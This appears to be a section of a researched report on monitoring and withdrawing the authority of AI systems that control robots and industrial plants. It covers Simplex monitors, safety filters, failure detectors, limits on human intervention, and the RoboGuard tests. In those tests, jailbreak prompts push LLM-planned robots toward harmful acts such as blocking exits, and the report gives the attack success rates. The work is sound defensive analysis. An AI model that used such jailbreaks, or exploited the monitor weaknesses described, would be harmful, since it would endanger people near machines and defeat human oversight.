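Version numbers should transfer well to robots. At Shajari's speed, an industrial robot controller that compared numbers 500 times a second would use 40 microseconds of each second on the comparisons. Even if each comparison took a thousand times longer, they would use only 4% of the controller's time. Making sure the controller has the current number is harder, but a lease can help. If every renewal carries the current number, the controller receives any change with the next renewal, or stops when renewals cease.

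Where the comparison takes place matters more for a robot than for a trade, because a robot keeps moving after it accepts a chunk of actions. On one of the robots that use π0, the model described earlier, a full chunk would last 2.5 seconds. If a gateway checked the number only when a chunk arrived and then blocked the next one, a controller that kept playing the old chunk could keep the robot moving for much of that time. The robot controller therefore has to compare the numbers before each action. This also leaves little time for permissions to change between the check and the movement, which is harder to ensure when an outside broker does the check.

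Shajari's prototype uses a single version number for all of an agent's permissions, so any change to them invalidates every action the agent has pending, including actions that the change does not affect. During an exit, lowering a robot's speed limit could also cancel its command to keep gripping a crate, and the robot might drop it. Shajari mentions separate version numbers for separate tasks or resources as a possible extension. Alternatively, Zhu and Wang's rule for shared work suggests giving the fallback controller its own grant from the site. The grip then passes to that grant in a single step, so at least one controller is always holding the crate.

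Fences do not undo effects that have already happened. Zhu and Wang record those effects and leave any correction to a separate, authorised action. They also state that their proof does not cover whether anything physical has stopped. With a fence in place, the reactor still needs its stored setpoint, and a moving robot needs a controller to brake it.

Sensors can measure whether a machine is moving, which is an advantage over remote software. A robot maker may not reveal what its controller has queued, which by Zhu and Wang's reasoning makes the verdict "indeterminate". But if the joint sensors show no motion, the brakes are on and STO is active, a queued command cannot drive the motors until someone restores power. The controller should empty its queue or reject the old version number before the motors can produce torque again.

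### What government guidance asks for

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) takes its short name here from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which wrote it with its Australian counterpart and the other agencies. It is addressed to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure and is voluntary. On failsafes, it asks them to:

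- make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control;
- set thresholds for switching to non-AI systems, for example when the AI system's output falls below performance or safety limits;
- let AI systems fail without disrupting critical operations;
- add the new ways in which an AI system can fail, and how to bypass or replace it, to existing safety and incident procedures.

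CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access to the plant's network. This works for an AI system that only advises operators, but one that writes setpoints needs a route back in, and a command gateway could provide a narrow one. The guidance also recommends logging the AI system under a different identity from people and other machines. A gateway could use that identity to block the AI system's commands without blocking an operator's.

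Operators should also agree with vendors on when AI features can be turned off, and keep control of that decision. The guidance suggests asking whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. For revocation, the fallback controller in particular should not need that connection, since losing it may be the reason for switching to the fallback.

The guidance recommends limiting how much AI controls equipment without a person involved, partly because of delays. It also warns that when an AI system directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. A person could intervene in time at the reactor, but probably not at the compressor. Reverting to manual control also requires operators who can run the equipment themselves, and those who rely on AI may lose that skill.

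The recommendations on failsafes don't give response times or specify which component should carry out the switch to a fallback. A plant could therefore follow all of them and still have a fallback that starts too late. Sectors differ too much for one response time to suit them all, so each site has to set its own deadline, name the enforcement point that will meet it, and measure the actual delay.

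## Withdrawing authority when a physical limit is near

The simplest triggers for switching to a fallback compare measurements such as distance, speed or temperature with physical limits, and they need no information about the AI system's task. For example, a monitor can calculate whether the warehouse robot can still stop before it reaches a wall, regardless of why the robot is driving towards it.

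Because braking and cooling take time, the monitor has to act while a fallback controller can still keep the machine within the limit.

### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is a long-established design for this. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. It has three components:

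- a high-performance controller, such as an AI system, that nobody has verified;
- a fallback controller that is simple enough to verify;
- a monitor that chooses which of the two commands the machine.

A typical control cycle works as follows:

1. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The AI system proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to by the next check.
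4. If the fallback controller could recover from that state, the command goes to the actuator.
5. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the command and the fallback controller takes over.
6. The AI system regains control only once the machine is well within its limits, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

The switching rule relies on the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback controller can bring the machine to safety without breaking a limit. The monitor allows only commands that keep the machine inside this region, so the fallback controller can still bring it to safety if the monitor blocks the next command.

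Step 6 restores authority without a review. This may be acceptable after a brief disturbance, such as someone bumping into the machine, but not if the AI system keeps driving it at walls. A designer could allow a fixed number of automatic restorations and require a person's approval after that.

### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight at a wall and its fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. By the stopping-distance formula given earlier, leaving out the delay before braking, the robot can recover if

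d ≥ v²/(2a) + m

where d is now its distance from the wall, and the deceleration a (1.6 m/s²) and margin m (0.20 m) are the same as before. At 1.2 m/s, it needs 0.65 m. At half that speed, it needs only 0.31 m. The recoverable region is therefore a set of combinations of distance and speed.

If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the robot is 0.80 m from the wall at 1.2 m/s, the decision depends on the proposed command:

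- *Hold the speed.* At the next check, the robot would be 0.68 m away and need 0.65 m. The monitor allows the command.
- *Speed up at 1.0 m/s².* The robot would be about 0.68 m away but need 0.73 m, because it would be moving faster. The monitor blocks the command.

If the robot holds its speed until the next check, the fallback controller brakes, because another 0.1 seconds at 1.2 m/s would bring the robot to 0.56 m from the wall, outside the recoverable region. The robot stops 0.23 m from the wall.

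The reactor also has a recoverable region. In the earlier example, the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute and keeps rising at that rate for three minutes after the fallback acts. The fallback must therefore act before the temperature reaches 24 °C above normal to keep it below the 30 °C limit. If the temperature were rising by 4 °C a minute, the fallback would have to act before it reached 18 °C above normal. A fixed trigger at 20 °C would be early enough in the first case but too late in the second.

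### Altering a command instead of replacing the controller

A *safety filter* makes the smallest change to the AI system's command that will keep the machine safe. This narrows the AI system's authority without ending it.

Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*, usually written h, which measures how much room the machine has left. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter accepts a command only if

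dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that command, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In words, the remaining room may shrink, but no faster than a fixed proportion of itself per second. The permitted rate falls to zero as the machine nears the edge, so the machine never crosses it. If the AI system's command fails this test, the filter substitutes the closest command that passes.

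For the robot and the wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus the margin, d − 0.20. Driving toward the wall at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. If α is 1 per second, the robot can keep its full 1.2 m/s until it is 1.40 m from the wall. The filter limits it to 0.8 m/s at 1.00 m and to 0.5 m/s at 0.70 m. The AI system can still choose any lower speed or back away.

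A larger α lets the robot drive fast for longer, but it then has to brake harder. To follow the speed limit, the robot must decelerate at α × v, which at full speed is 1.2 m/s² when α is 1. When α is 2, the filter would require 2.4 m/s², which is more than the brakes can provide. One remedy is to subtract the braking distance from h as well, so that h reaches zero at the edge of the recoverable region, while the robot can still stop.

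*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reviews several weaknesses of these filters. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can turn the correction on and off repeatedly, which makes the machine jerk and wears out its actuators. Actuator limits or conflicting constraints can leave no acceptable command. For some machines, the search for the closest safe command may not finish in time. Valid barrier functions are also hard to find for complex machines. A filter therefore needs a fallback controller for the cases it cannot solve.

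Jäger and colleagues also consider blending, which gradually shifts the weight from the AI system's command to the fallback's. But the two commands can cancel out. If the AI system steers left around a pillar and the fallback steers right, the average may point straight at the pillar.

### Neural networks with a simple fallback

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on two machines controlled by neural networks. For each machine, one computer ran two isolated virtual machines, one for the neural network and the other for the monitor and the fallback controller. Only the second virtual machine could command the motors.

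The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor keeps a pole upright by swinging the arm that holds it. The monitor used the angles and speeds of the pole and arm to calculate a number that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback took over when the number reached 1, and the network regained control when the number fell below 0.1. In one demonstration, the network drove the pole towards instability after a push, and the fallback rebalanced it.

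The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds, and calculating the number took less than half a microsecond. The full exchange with the neural network was much less predictable, taking between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle. The monitor also checked that the network's output was recent, so late output could trigger the fallback.

To save time, the monitor checked the pendulum's current state instead of predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could in principle push the pendulum beyond recovery between checks. They never saw this happen, and they had deliberately made a cautious estimate of which states were recoverable.

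The second machine was a wheeled rover that used a camera and a laser scanner to drive down a corridor with obstacles. Nesti and colleagues recommend a safety envelope when it is difficult to write equations that cover every unsafe situation, and they gave the rover three safety zones based on measured distances. They report that the fallback helped prevent failures on both machines. Zones are easier to define than a recoverable region, but using them does not prove that the fallback can recover from every state they allow.

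### Several fallback controllers

Jäger and colleagues gave a delivery robot two fallback controllers. One drove at 1.0 m/s and could recover from more states, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and recovered faster. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path, as it would on a pavement.

They calculated the recoverable regions in advance for different bends in the path, which took about 100 minutes for each controller setting. On the road, the monitor looked up the regions for the bends ahead and allowed a command if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the monitor could also switch to the faster fallback once that fallback could complete it.

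The design was tested with the main controller's steering reversed. The first tests used a simulation based on the same equations as the recoverable regions, with the monitor predicting one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead. The robot stayed within 0.982 m of its path in all 4,000 runs. Later tests used a simulator that included wheel slip and sensor noise, and then a real robot. In the table, the simulator column covers each fallback used alone, and the last two columns combine all settings.

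| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Largest deviation, realistic simulator | Largest deviation, real robot | Violations of the 1 m limit, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 in 48 interventions |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 in 58 interventions |
| 0.50 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 in 129 interventions |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 in 70 interventions |

The proof was correct for the modeled robot, but the real robot slipped and responded late. Predicting further ahead helped because it made the monitor switch earlier. Jäger and colleagues found the necessary look-ahead by testing, so the original proof does not cover it. They suggest including slip and actuator delay in the calculation.

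On the real robot, all three violations at 0.50 seconds happened when it used both fallbacks and the monitor switched directly to the faster one during a recovery. A robot with only one fallback can't fail this way. The benefit of having two had been small in the first simulation, where the main controller strayed 0.44 m on average before a fallback took over, compared with 0.41 m or 0.39 m with a single fallback.

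With a look-ahead of 0.60 seconds, the same monitor then supervised a neural network trained on human driving. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, excluding the start and end of the route. The fallback intervened briefly about once per run.

Over 81,749 cycles on the real robot, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to make a decision, and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The interval between checks matters more, because this robot runs its control loop every 50 milliseconds, which is as long as the warehouse robot's deadline when a person approaches from 2.0 m away.

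### Letting the monitor use the AI system's output

A cautious monitor may stop a machine when nothing is wrong. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem in self-driving cars. They started from an older design, Perception Simplex, in which a simple laser-based detector makes the car brake for obstacles that the AI system has missed. Engineers can calculate how tall an object must be at each distance to guarantee detection, and from that a safe maximum speed. But the detector does not identify lanes, so the car may brake for an object outside its path.

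In Synergistic Simplex, the monitor uses lane positions from the AI system. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles elsewhere. Safety engineers normally keep unverified AI output out of a monitor, but Bansal and colleagues prove that some of it is acceptable if it comes from a function independent of the one being monitored. Lane detection qualifies if it neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. An image-processing step that feeds into obstacle detection does not qualify, because a single fault there could cause errors in both the AI system and the monitor.

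The proof assumes that sensors work, obstacles stand still and the monitor never approves an unsafe action. It does not cover errors in lane detection. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car that cannot find its lane is unsafe with either design. But if lane and obstacle detection failed together, the older design would still brake for the obstacle, and the new one might not.

They tested both designs in simulation, with ten runs for each combination of design and scenario. To imitate an AI system that had missed an obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the AI system crashed every time when it drove without a monitor. Both designs prevented every collision, but the car never finished the route because each run ended when it stopped. With an obstacle near the lane, there were no crashes. The car finished the route in all ten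 runs without a monitor, in one with the older design, and in seven with Synergistic Simplex.

Their design also lets the AI system submit a new plan when the first is unsafe. The monitor reports which constraint the first plan would break, then checks the new one. If that is also unsafe, the fallback takes over. In a separate simulator, this let the car finish 29 of 39 routes despite a missed obstacle in its lane. Replanning worked when the planner changed lanes before the car reached the braking zone, so the time allowed for a second plan has to fit within the revocation deadline. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both features in one system.

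### Limits that stopped the robot from working

Counting prevented violations can make a bad monitor look good. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, report this problem in their own system, which placed four checks between learned robot skills and a simulated arm:

- a speed limit;
- a workspace boundary;
- a keep-out zone;
- a "force limit" that measured the size of the commanded movement instead of force, and so acted as a second speed limit.

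The researchers ran six tasks, attempting each 50 times with the checks on and 50 times with them off. During the attempts, they injected bursts of commands to move the arm too fast, towards the boundary or sharply downwards. On the five tasks with a single arm, the checks removed 98.2% to 100% of violations and took 0.025 to 0.029 milliseconds per action. With the checks on, the robot completed none of the six tasks.

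The main cause was the keep-out zone, a 10 cm square in the middle of the area where the arm had to work. The software widened the zone by 8 cm on every side and replaced the whole command with zeros whenever the robot's hand was inside the widened zone. This happened to at least 97.9% of actions on the single-arm tasks and 75.1% on the two-arm task. Commands to leave the zone became zeros too, so the arm could not get out by itself. A better fallback would have moved the arm out slowly.

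The completion rates are weak evidence that the checks had stopped the robot. The robot never completed the single-arm tasks, with the checks on or off. Four of those tasks used untrained skills, and the fifth used a trained skill that failed every time. On the two-arm task, success fell from 2.0% to zero, a difference of one attempt in 50. The share of commands replaced with zeros is much stronger evidence.

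In an earlier version, the software also wrongly gave the checks a default position instead of the hand's real one. That position was inside the keep-out zone, so the checks blocked every command. Qin and colleagues fixed this for the test described here, but the badly placed zone was enough to stop the arm.

On the two-arm task, the checks removed only 34.9% of violations, leaving 3,973 of 6,099. The checks tracked only the first arm's hand, so the second arm could leave the workspace undetected. They also did not monitor forces between the two arms.

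Qin and colleagues originally recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task. They recommend checking that the limits allow a movement known to be safe and that the monitor receives the machine's actual position. Both checks take little effort and would have revealed these faults before the main experiment.

### What physical limits cannot cover

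All these methods need a correct estimate of the machine's state and surroundings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex for machines that use large general-purpose AI models. It warns, however, that perception errors carry over into the description of the world that later checks rely on, and recommends that perception software report "unknown" when its confidence is low. The Cruise taxi's software had stopped tracking the pedestrian, so a rule requiring a minimum distance from pedestrians would not have kept the taxi still.

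The model of the machine also has to be accurate. On the wet floor described earlier, the warehouse robot needs 0.90 m to brake. A monitor set for a dry floor would not brake until the robot was 0.65 m from the wall, so the robot would hit it. The fallback also has to work in practice, and the standing stop for two-legged robots often did not. None of the experiments in this section involved a chemical plant, where an accurate model may be harder to obtain because the heat released depends on the materials in the vessel.

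Finally, someone has to be able to write the limit down. Many harmful acts break no limit on speed, force, distance or temperature:

- The warehouse robot gently sets a pallet of oxidiser down beside flammable solvents.
- It parks across a fire exit.
- A care robot hands a patient someone else's medicine.
- The reactor's AI system chooses a setpoint meant for another product, and the vessel makes a contaminated batch at a normal temperature.

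A Simplex monitor would allow every command in these examples, because the machine could stop safely at any moment. Tighter limits would not help, since a slower robot would still deliver the wrong medicine. Designers can turn some of these cases into physical limits if they anticipate them, for example by marking fire exits as places where the robot may not stop. The medicine case is harder to turn into a physical limit, because handing over a bottle is harmless or dangerous depending on whose it is, and a monitor would have to interpret what the action means.

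## Judging whether the AI system's behaviour is acceptable

A care robot can move slowly and smoothly, with no component reporting an error, and still hand a patient the wrong medicine because its software has misread the label. This is an example of what Or calls a *silent failure*, in which an autonomous system acts with high apparent confidence on a picture of the world that is incorrect, incomplete or physically impossible. Sensor drift, blocked views and situations unlike the training data can cause silent failures.

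Or's formal definition covers two cases. The first is when the system authorises an action that it would have rejected given the true state of the world. The second is when it authorises an action without enough evidence, whatever the outcome. A robot that hands over a bottle without reading the label has therefore failed even if the bottle is the right one. The second case is more useful to a designer because a monitor cannot determine the true state while the machine is running, but it can assess how good the evidence is.

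Or lists seven functions that a runtime check should cover. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Function | Question | Example of a problem or response |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Does the action fit the task and what people intended? | The robot fetches solvent when someone asks for water |
| State of the world | Is the current picture reliable enough for this action? | Glare hides half the label |
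| Physical feasibility | Can the machine do this within its limits? | The crate is too heavy for the arm |
| Place and operation | Do the site's rules allow this here and now? | The robot parks across a fire exit |
| Timing | Will the action stay safe over the next few seconds? | A child is walking towards the drop-off point |
| Fallback | What replaces the action if a check fails? | The robot keeps hold of the bottle and calls a nurse |
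| Audit | Can someone reconstruct the decision later? | The log keeps the image of the label |

The physical limits described earlier cover feasibility and part of timing. Or drew the list from other researchers' work rather than from an experiment, and he heads a company in this field, so he has a commercial interest in such checks being needed.

When the evidence is uncertain, a cautious rule is to authorise an action only if it would be acceptable in every state consistent with that evidence. For example, if the camera image doesn't show clearly whether a label reads "Hall" or "Hale", the robot must not give the bottle to either patient. The rule is sound, but it makes the robot stop whenever its view is poor, and it works only if the software detects its own uncertainty.

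### Monitors that read the robot's own model

A monitor can recognise trouble by comparing the current run with past ones. A neural network turns each camera image and instruction into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar situations. The monitor can store embeddings from earlier successes and failures, then measure which group the current embedding is closer to.

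*SAFE* (2025) tested this and other methods on vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulation. It measured each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. On average, the best embedding comparison reached 81% on tasks like those it had stored and 74% on new tasks.

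The method that gives *SAFE* its name uses a small neural network instead of stored examples. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the VLA on several tasks and label each run as a success or a failure.
2. They record the numbers in the VLA's final layer, just before the model turns them into actions.
3. They train the small network to convert those numbers into a failure score.
4. They set an alarm threshold for each moment of a run, using the scores of successful runs.

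Two versions of the network averaged 77% and 78% on new tasks. They added less than a millisecond to each run of the VLA, and the warehouse robot would move about a millimetre in that time. Measures based on the probabilities the VLA assigned to its own output averaged only 54% to 62% on new tasks. A model's confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether it was about to fail, which supports Or's concern.

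With a score of 78%, the successful run still ranks above the failed one in more than a fifth of such pairs. The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that limits how often successful runs raise an alarm. A designer who chooses 5% should see alarms in at most 5% of successful runs, provided that new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A new task may not meet that condition.

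*SAFE* caught some confident mistakes. In simulation, its score rose past the threshold when a robot missed its grasp and then "placed" an object it wasn't holding. On a real arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped from its gripper, so it could stop the robot from carrying on but couldn't prevent the drop.

The training labels limit what such a monitor can learn, because they record whether the robot completed its task, not whether it should have. If someone tells a robot to put oxidiser beside solvents and it does so, the run counts as a success.

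*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a more recent design, uses only successful runs to train a simple linear formula that estimates from a VLA's internal activity how much of the task remains. The monitor subtracts the share that should remain at that moment from this estimate. For example, if a task normally takes 20 seconds, 0.5 of it should remain after 10 seconds. If the formula estimates 0.8 instead, the difference of 0.3 means the robot is about six seconds behind.

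This check should reveal a robot that has stalled, but it would probably also flag one that had sensibly waited for someone to pass. It could miss a robot that was carrying the wrong bottle on schedule.

### Comparing successive plans, and asking a second model

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) combined two monitors in a system called Sentinel. The first checks whether successive plans agree. A robot that predicts 50 actions and predicts again after carrying out 25 has two predictions for the same 25 actions. If successive predictions keep disagreeing, the robot is probably behaving erratically.

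Sentinel checks whether a robot's new plan is consistent with its last one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which describes the same design, explains that a policy that plans ahead behaves as if it had an internal simulation of the world. In familiar conditions the simulation should be accurate, so the new plan should differ little from the last. Two good plans can still differ, since a robot may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, so Sentinel samples many plans each time and compares each set statistically with the previous one. It adds up the differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds that of 95% of successful runs.

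But a robot can pursue a wrong plan consistently, so Sentinel has a second monitor, a vision-language model. It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time allowed. It reasons step by step and then answers "ok" or "failure".

The next table shows results for two simulated robots closing a box of a size not used in training. They succeeded in 41% of attempts.

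| Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings compared with past successes | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement between plans | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-4o judging a single image | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o judging a video | 69% | 5% |
| Sentinel (plan agreement and GPT-4o video) | 100% | 10% |

The embedding monitors treated everything unfamiliar as a failure. They had only examples of success, whereas the comparison in *SAFE* also used failures. A robot in a real warehouse constantly encounters boxes of new sizes, so such a monitor would make it almost useless outside familiar conditions. GPT-4o had a different problem with single images, which did not show whether the robots were making progress.

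In other simulated tests, most failures were consistent, such as stalling or drifting from the task. Plan agreement caught only 44% of these. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% but also raised the share of false alarms by 7 percentage points. Silent failures are often consistent, because nothing prompts a robot to change its plan when its picture of the world is stable but false.

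Plan agreement also worked less well on larger models. In the *SAFE* tests it averaged 65% on new tasks, and with π0 on one set of tasks it did no better than guessing. Those tests sampled 10 plans at a time, while Agia and colleagues used 256. Sampling even 10 plans made π0 take about one and a half times as long to produce actions, and made a related model, π0-FAST, take more than twice as long.

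In tests on a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised a false alarm in one of ten successful runs. This is encouraging, but a monitor that catches only 74% of failures would catch all ten about one time in 20. The average detection time of 9.6 seconds is measured from the start of the attempt, so it does not show how long the robot had been failing before the alarm.

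GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, enough time for the warehouse robot to travel almost 17 m. Agia and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because a robot that is merely failing to make progress does not need urgent intervention. That is reasonable for a stalled robot, but less so for another of their examples, a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place, if the object is medicine and the robot leaves it with the wrong person. Newer models may answer faster, but a designer would need to know the longest delay on the actual network, not the average.

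### Checking plans against written rules

A monitor that looks for failure cannot recognise a forbidden task that is going well. For that, it needs the rules. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, which checks a plan before the robot carries it out:

1. The designer writes general rules, such as not harming people, and describes what the robot can do.
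2. The robot builds a map of its surroundings that labels areas and objects.
3. A large language model (LLM), separate from the planner, applies the rules to the map and writes precise constraints. For example, it may forbid the robot to go to the area in front of an emergency exit.
4. A conventional program checks the plan against those constraints. If the plan breaks one, the program replaces it with a plan that complies.

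The LLM that writes the constraints never sees the user's instructions, so a user cannot persuade it to make an exception. The last step comes with a mathematical proof that the final plan obeys the constraints, but not that the constraints are right.

The researchers tested RoboGuard with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The prompts asked a robot to do seven harmful things, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. In simulation, the strongest jailbreak prepared without access to RoboGuard produced an unsafe plan in 92.3% of attempts when the guard was off and 2.3% when it was on. When attackers could see all of RoboGuard's internal state, 5.2% of attempts succeeded. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 attempts. It also allowed every safe task, though only ten were tested.

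Without a jailbreak, the planner alone refused almost 99% of harmful requests. The large improvement therefore applies to deliberate attacks, and the tests provide less evidence about honest mistakes. The planner and the guard both used GPT-4o, so they could share blind spots. Some of the guard's errors involved context, such as whether a hammer was a tool or a weapon. When the researchers removed step-by-step reasoning, the rate of successful attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

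RoboGuard relies on the robot's map to catch bad instructions, and it can't detect a silent failure in the perception behind that map. In one test, someone told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore while the map contained nobody, then added a constraint once the robot had found a person. If the robot had failed to recognise the person, nothing would have triggered the constraint. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong map would cause safety failures.

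The same problem affects designs in which the safety system and the AI system exchange a lot of information. An Nvidia director told the Wall Street Journal, in the report Mint carried, that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often and with more context. Shared context can prevent unnecessary stops, but it can also pass a perception error from one system to the other unless the safety system has some sensors of its own.

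Checking a whole plan can reveal dangers that checking single actions would miss. Burak Oktenli, in an opinion piece about military systems for the Modern War Institute, points out that individually permissible steps can add up to serious harm. For example, moving a pallet of oxidiser to bay 4 may be fine, and so may moving solvents to bay 5 an hour later, but together the two moves could put incompatible chemicals too close to each other. A monitor needs a record of the first move to detect the problem with the second.

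Each RoboGuard check uses one LLM query and about 4,300 tokens (the short pieces of text that an LLM processes). Its designers consider this efficient enough to run while the robot is operating. But the token count alone does not determine how long a check takes, and the time available depends on the system being checked. A planner that issues a new plan every minute leaves much more time for a check than a policy that sends new motions twice a second.

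### How well general-purpose models recognise danger

Both Sentinel and RoboGuard rely on a general-purpose model to understand physical situations. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests from Google DeepMind that measures how well such models do this. Many of the test scenarios are based on reports from US hospital emergency departments. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

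The strongest models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the most likely kind of injury from written descriptions 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging whether an action would raise or lower the risk, with a top score of 74%. They also did worse with videos than with text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. A robot's monitor would have to judge actions from video, so the high scores on text are weak evidence of how well it would perform.

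Another test gave each model a picture and a limit, such as a maximum weight, and asked it to point to the objects a robot could handle. An answer counted as a violation if it included even one object that broke the limit. The reported violation rates for models tested in 2025 ranged from 38.6% to 75%. Limits on what a gripper can hold caused the most errors.

Eide and Holt use this result to argue that models fail to recognise the limits of their authority. They give the example of a care-home resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." The robot should recognise that it is not allowed to give medicine, refuse politely, call a nurse and record the request. But the ASIMOV-2.0 figure comes from models pointing at objects in 164 pictures. It shows that models overlook physical limits, so it is only indirect evidence of how they handle medicine and permission.

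A designer can make the insulin case easier by splitting it into two questions. The site can record whether this robot may give medicine, and a simple program can look that up. The AI judge then only has to decide whether handing over the object counts as giving medicine. The judge can still get this wrong, but it cannot grant the robot a new permission.

ASIMOV-2.0 also tested whether models could watch short generated videos and identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from the human answers by 0.75 seconds on average and were within half a second in 56% of videos. At full speed, the warehouse robot travels 0.90 m in 0.75 seconds. This error does not include the time a model needs to produce its answer. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower. Giving them more time to reason improved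 their results but made them slower.

The violation rates are for models from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. According to Eide and Holt, Google DeepMind introduced a successor test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. Anyone choosing a judge should ask for ASIMOV-Agentic results for the exact model and version they plan to use. Jindal and colleagues also showed that targeted training helps. After training on 200 examples with limits and pictures, their own model had a lower violation rate than any of the major models.

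### Why a small error rate causes thousands of false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks a robot once a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. That sounds accurate, but an hour contains 3,600 checks:

3,600 × 0.001 = 3.6 false alarms an hour

If a real problem occurs once every 1,000 hours, even a monitor that never misses one raises 3,600 false alarms for each real event. To reduce this to one false alarm per real event, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 3.6 million checks. Showing that a monitor achieves this would take about 3,000 hours of normal operation without a false alarm, assuming the checks are independent.

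Published monitors are far from that level. Sentinel's plan-agreement threshold allows an alarm in about 5% of successful runs. A robot doing 30-second tasks back to back would trigger about six false alarms an hour.

Requiring two alarms in a row adds a second of delay and reduces false alarms by an amount that depends on whether errors are independent. If they were, false alarms would fall from 3,600 to fewer than four per 1,000 hours. But a monitor that misreads a shadow will probably misread it again a second later. If half of the false alarms last that long, the rule only reduces them to 1,800 per 1,000 hours.

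Checking less often can reduce false alarms. A robot that hands over 20 bottles an hour needs only 20 checks of the recipient an hour, each just before it lets go. At the same error rate, that produces 20 false alarms in 1,000 hours, compared with 3,600 from checking every second. This approach suits harms that occur at a known moment, such as when a machine releases an object, opens a valve or loads a new setpoint, but not those that can occur at any time, such as when a person falls in front of a robot.

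The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what happens after each one. Slowing a robot for two seconds causes little disruption, but stopping it while it is lifting a patient may cause harm. Some designs therefore start with a mild precaution and wait for a slower judgement before withdrawing the AI system's authority.

Referring every alarm to a person shifts the burden of false alarms to staff. A fleet of 100 robots with this monitor would produce 360 false alarms an hour. If each took a minute to examine, examining them all would keep six people fully occupied.

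### What people can do in the time available

Chemical plants have long relied on operators to respond to alarms. Under EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, an average of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable for an operator. One robot with 3.6 false alarms an hour would be within that limit, but two such robots would exceed it. The limit concerns workload, and even an operator with plenty of time to check each alarm may dismiss a real one after dismissing thousands of false ones.

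Alarms can increase sharply during an emergency. In the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds, according to the UK's Health and Safety Executive. In the example reactor, an operator has seven minutes to correct a bad setpoint before the shutdown system acts, but could spend all of that time finding the alarm that matters.

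*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that human intervention gives limited protection when people notice a problem too late or lack the information, time or authority to act. For instance, Cruise's remote assistant responded too late, and JSR's operators were unsure of their authority to stop the AI.

Oktenli argues that a system has in practice acted without authority if it finishes an action before anyone can intervene. His article is about weapons and reports no experiments, but the calculation for the warehouse robot supports his argument. If a supervisor takes two seconds to recognise a problem and press a button, the robot travels 2.4 m before it begins to brake, so with only 2.0 m of clear floor it would already have hit the pallet.

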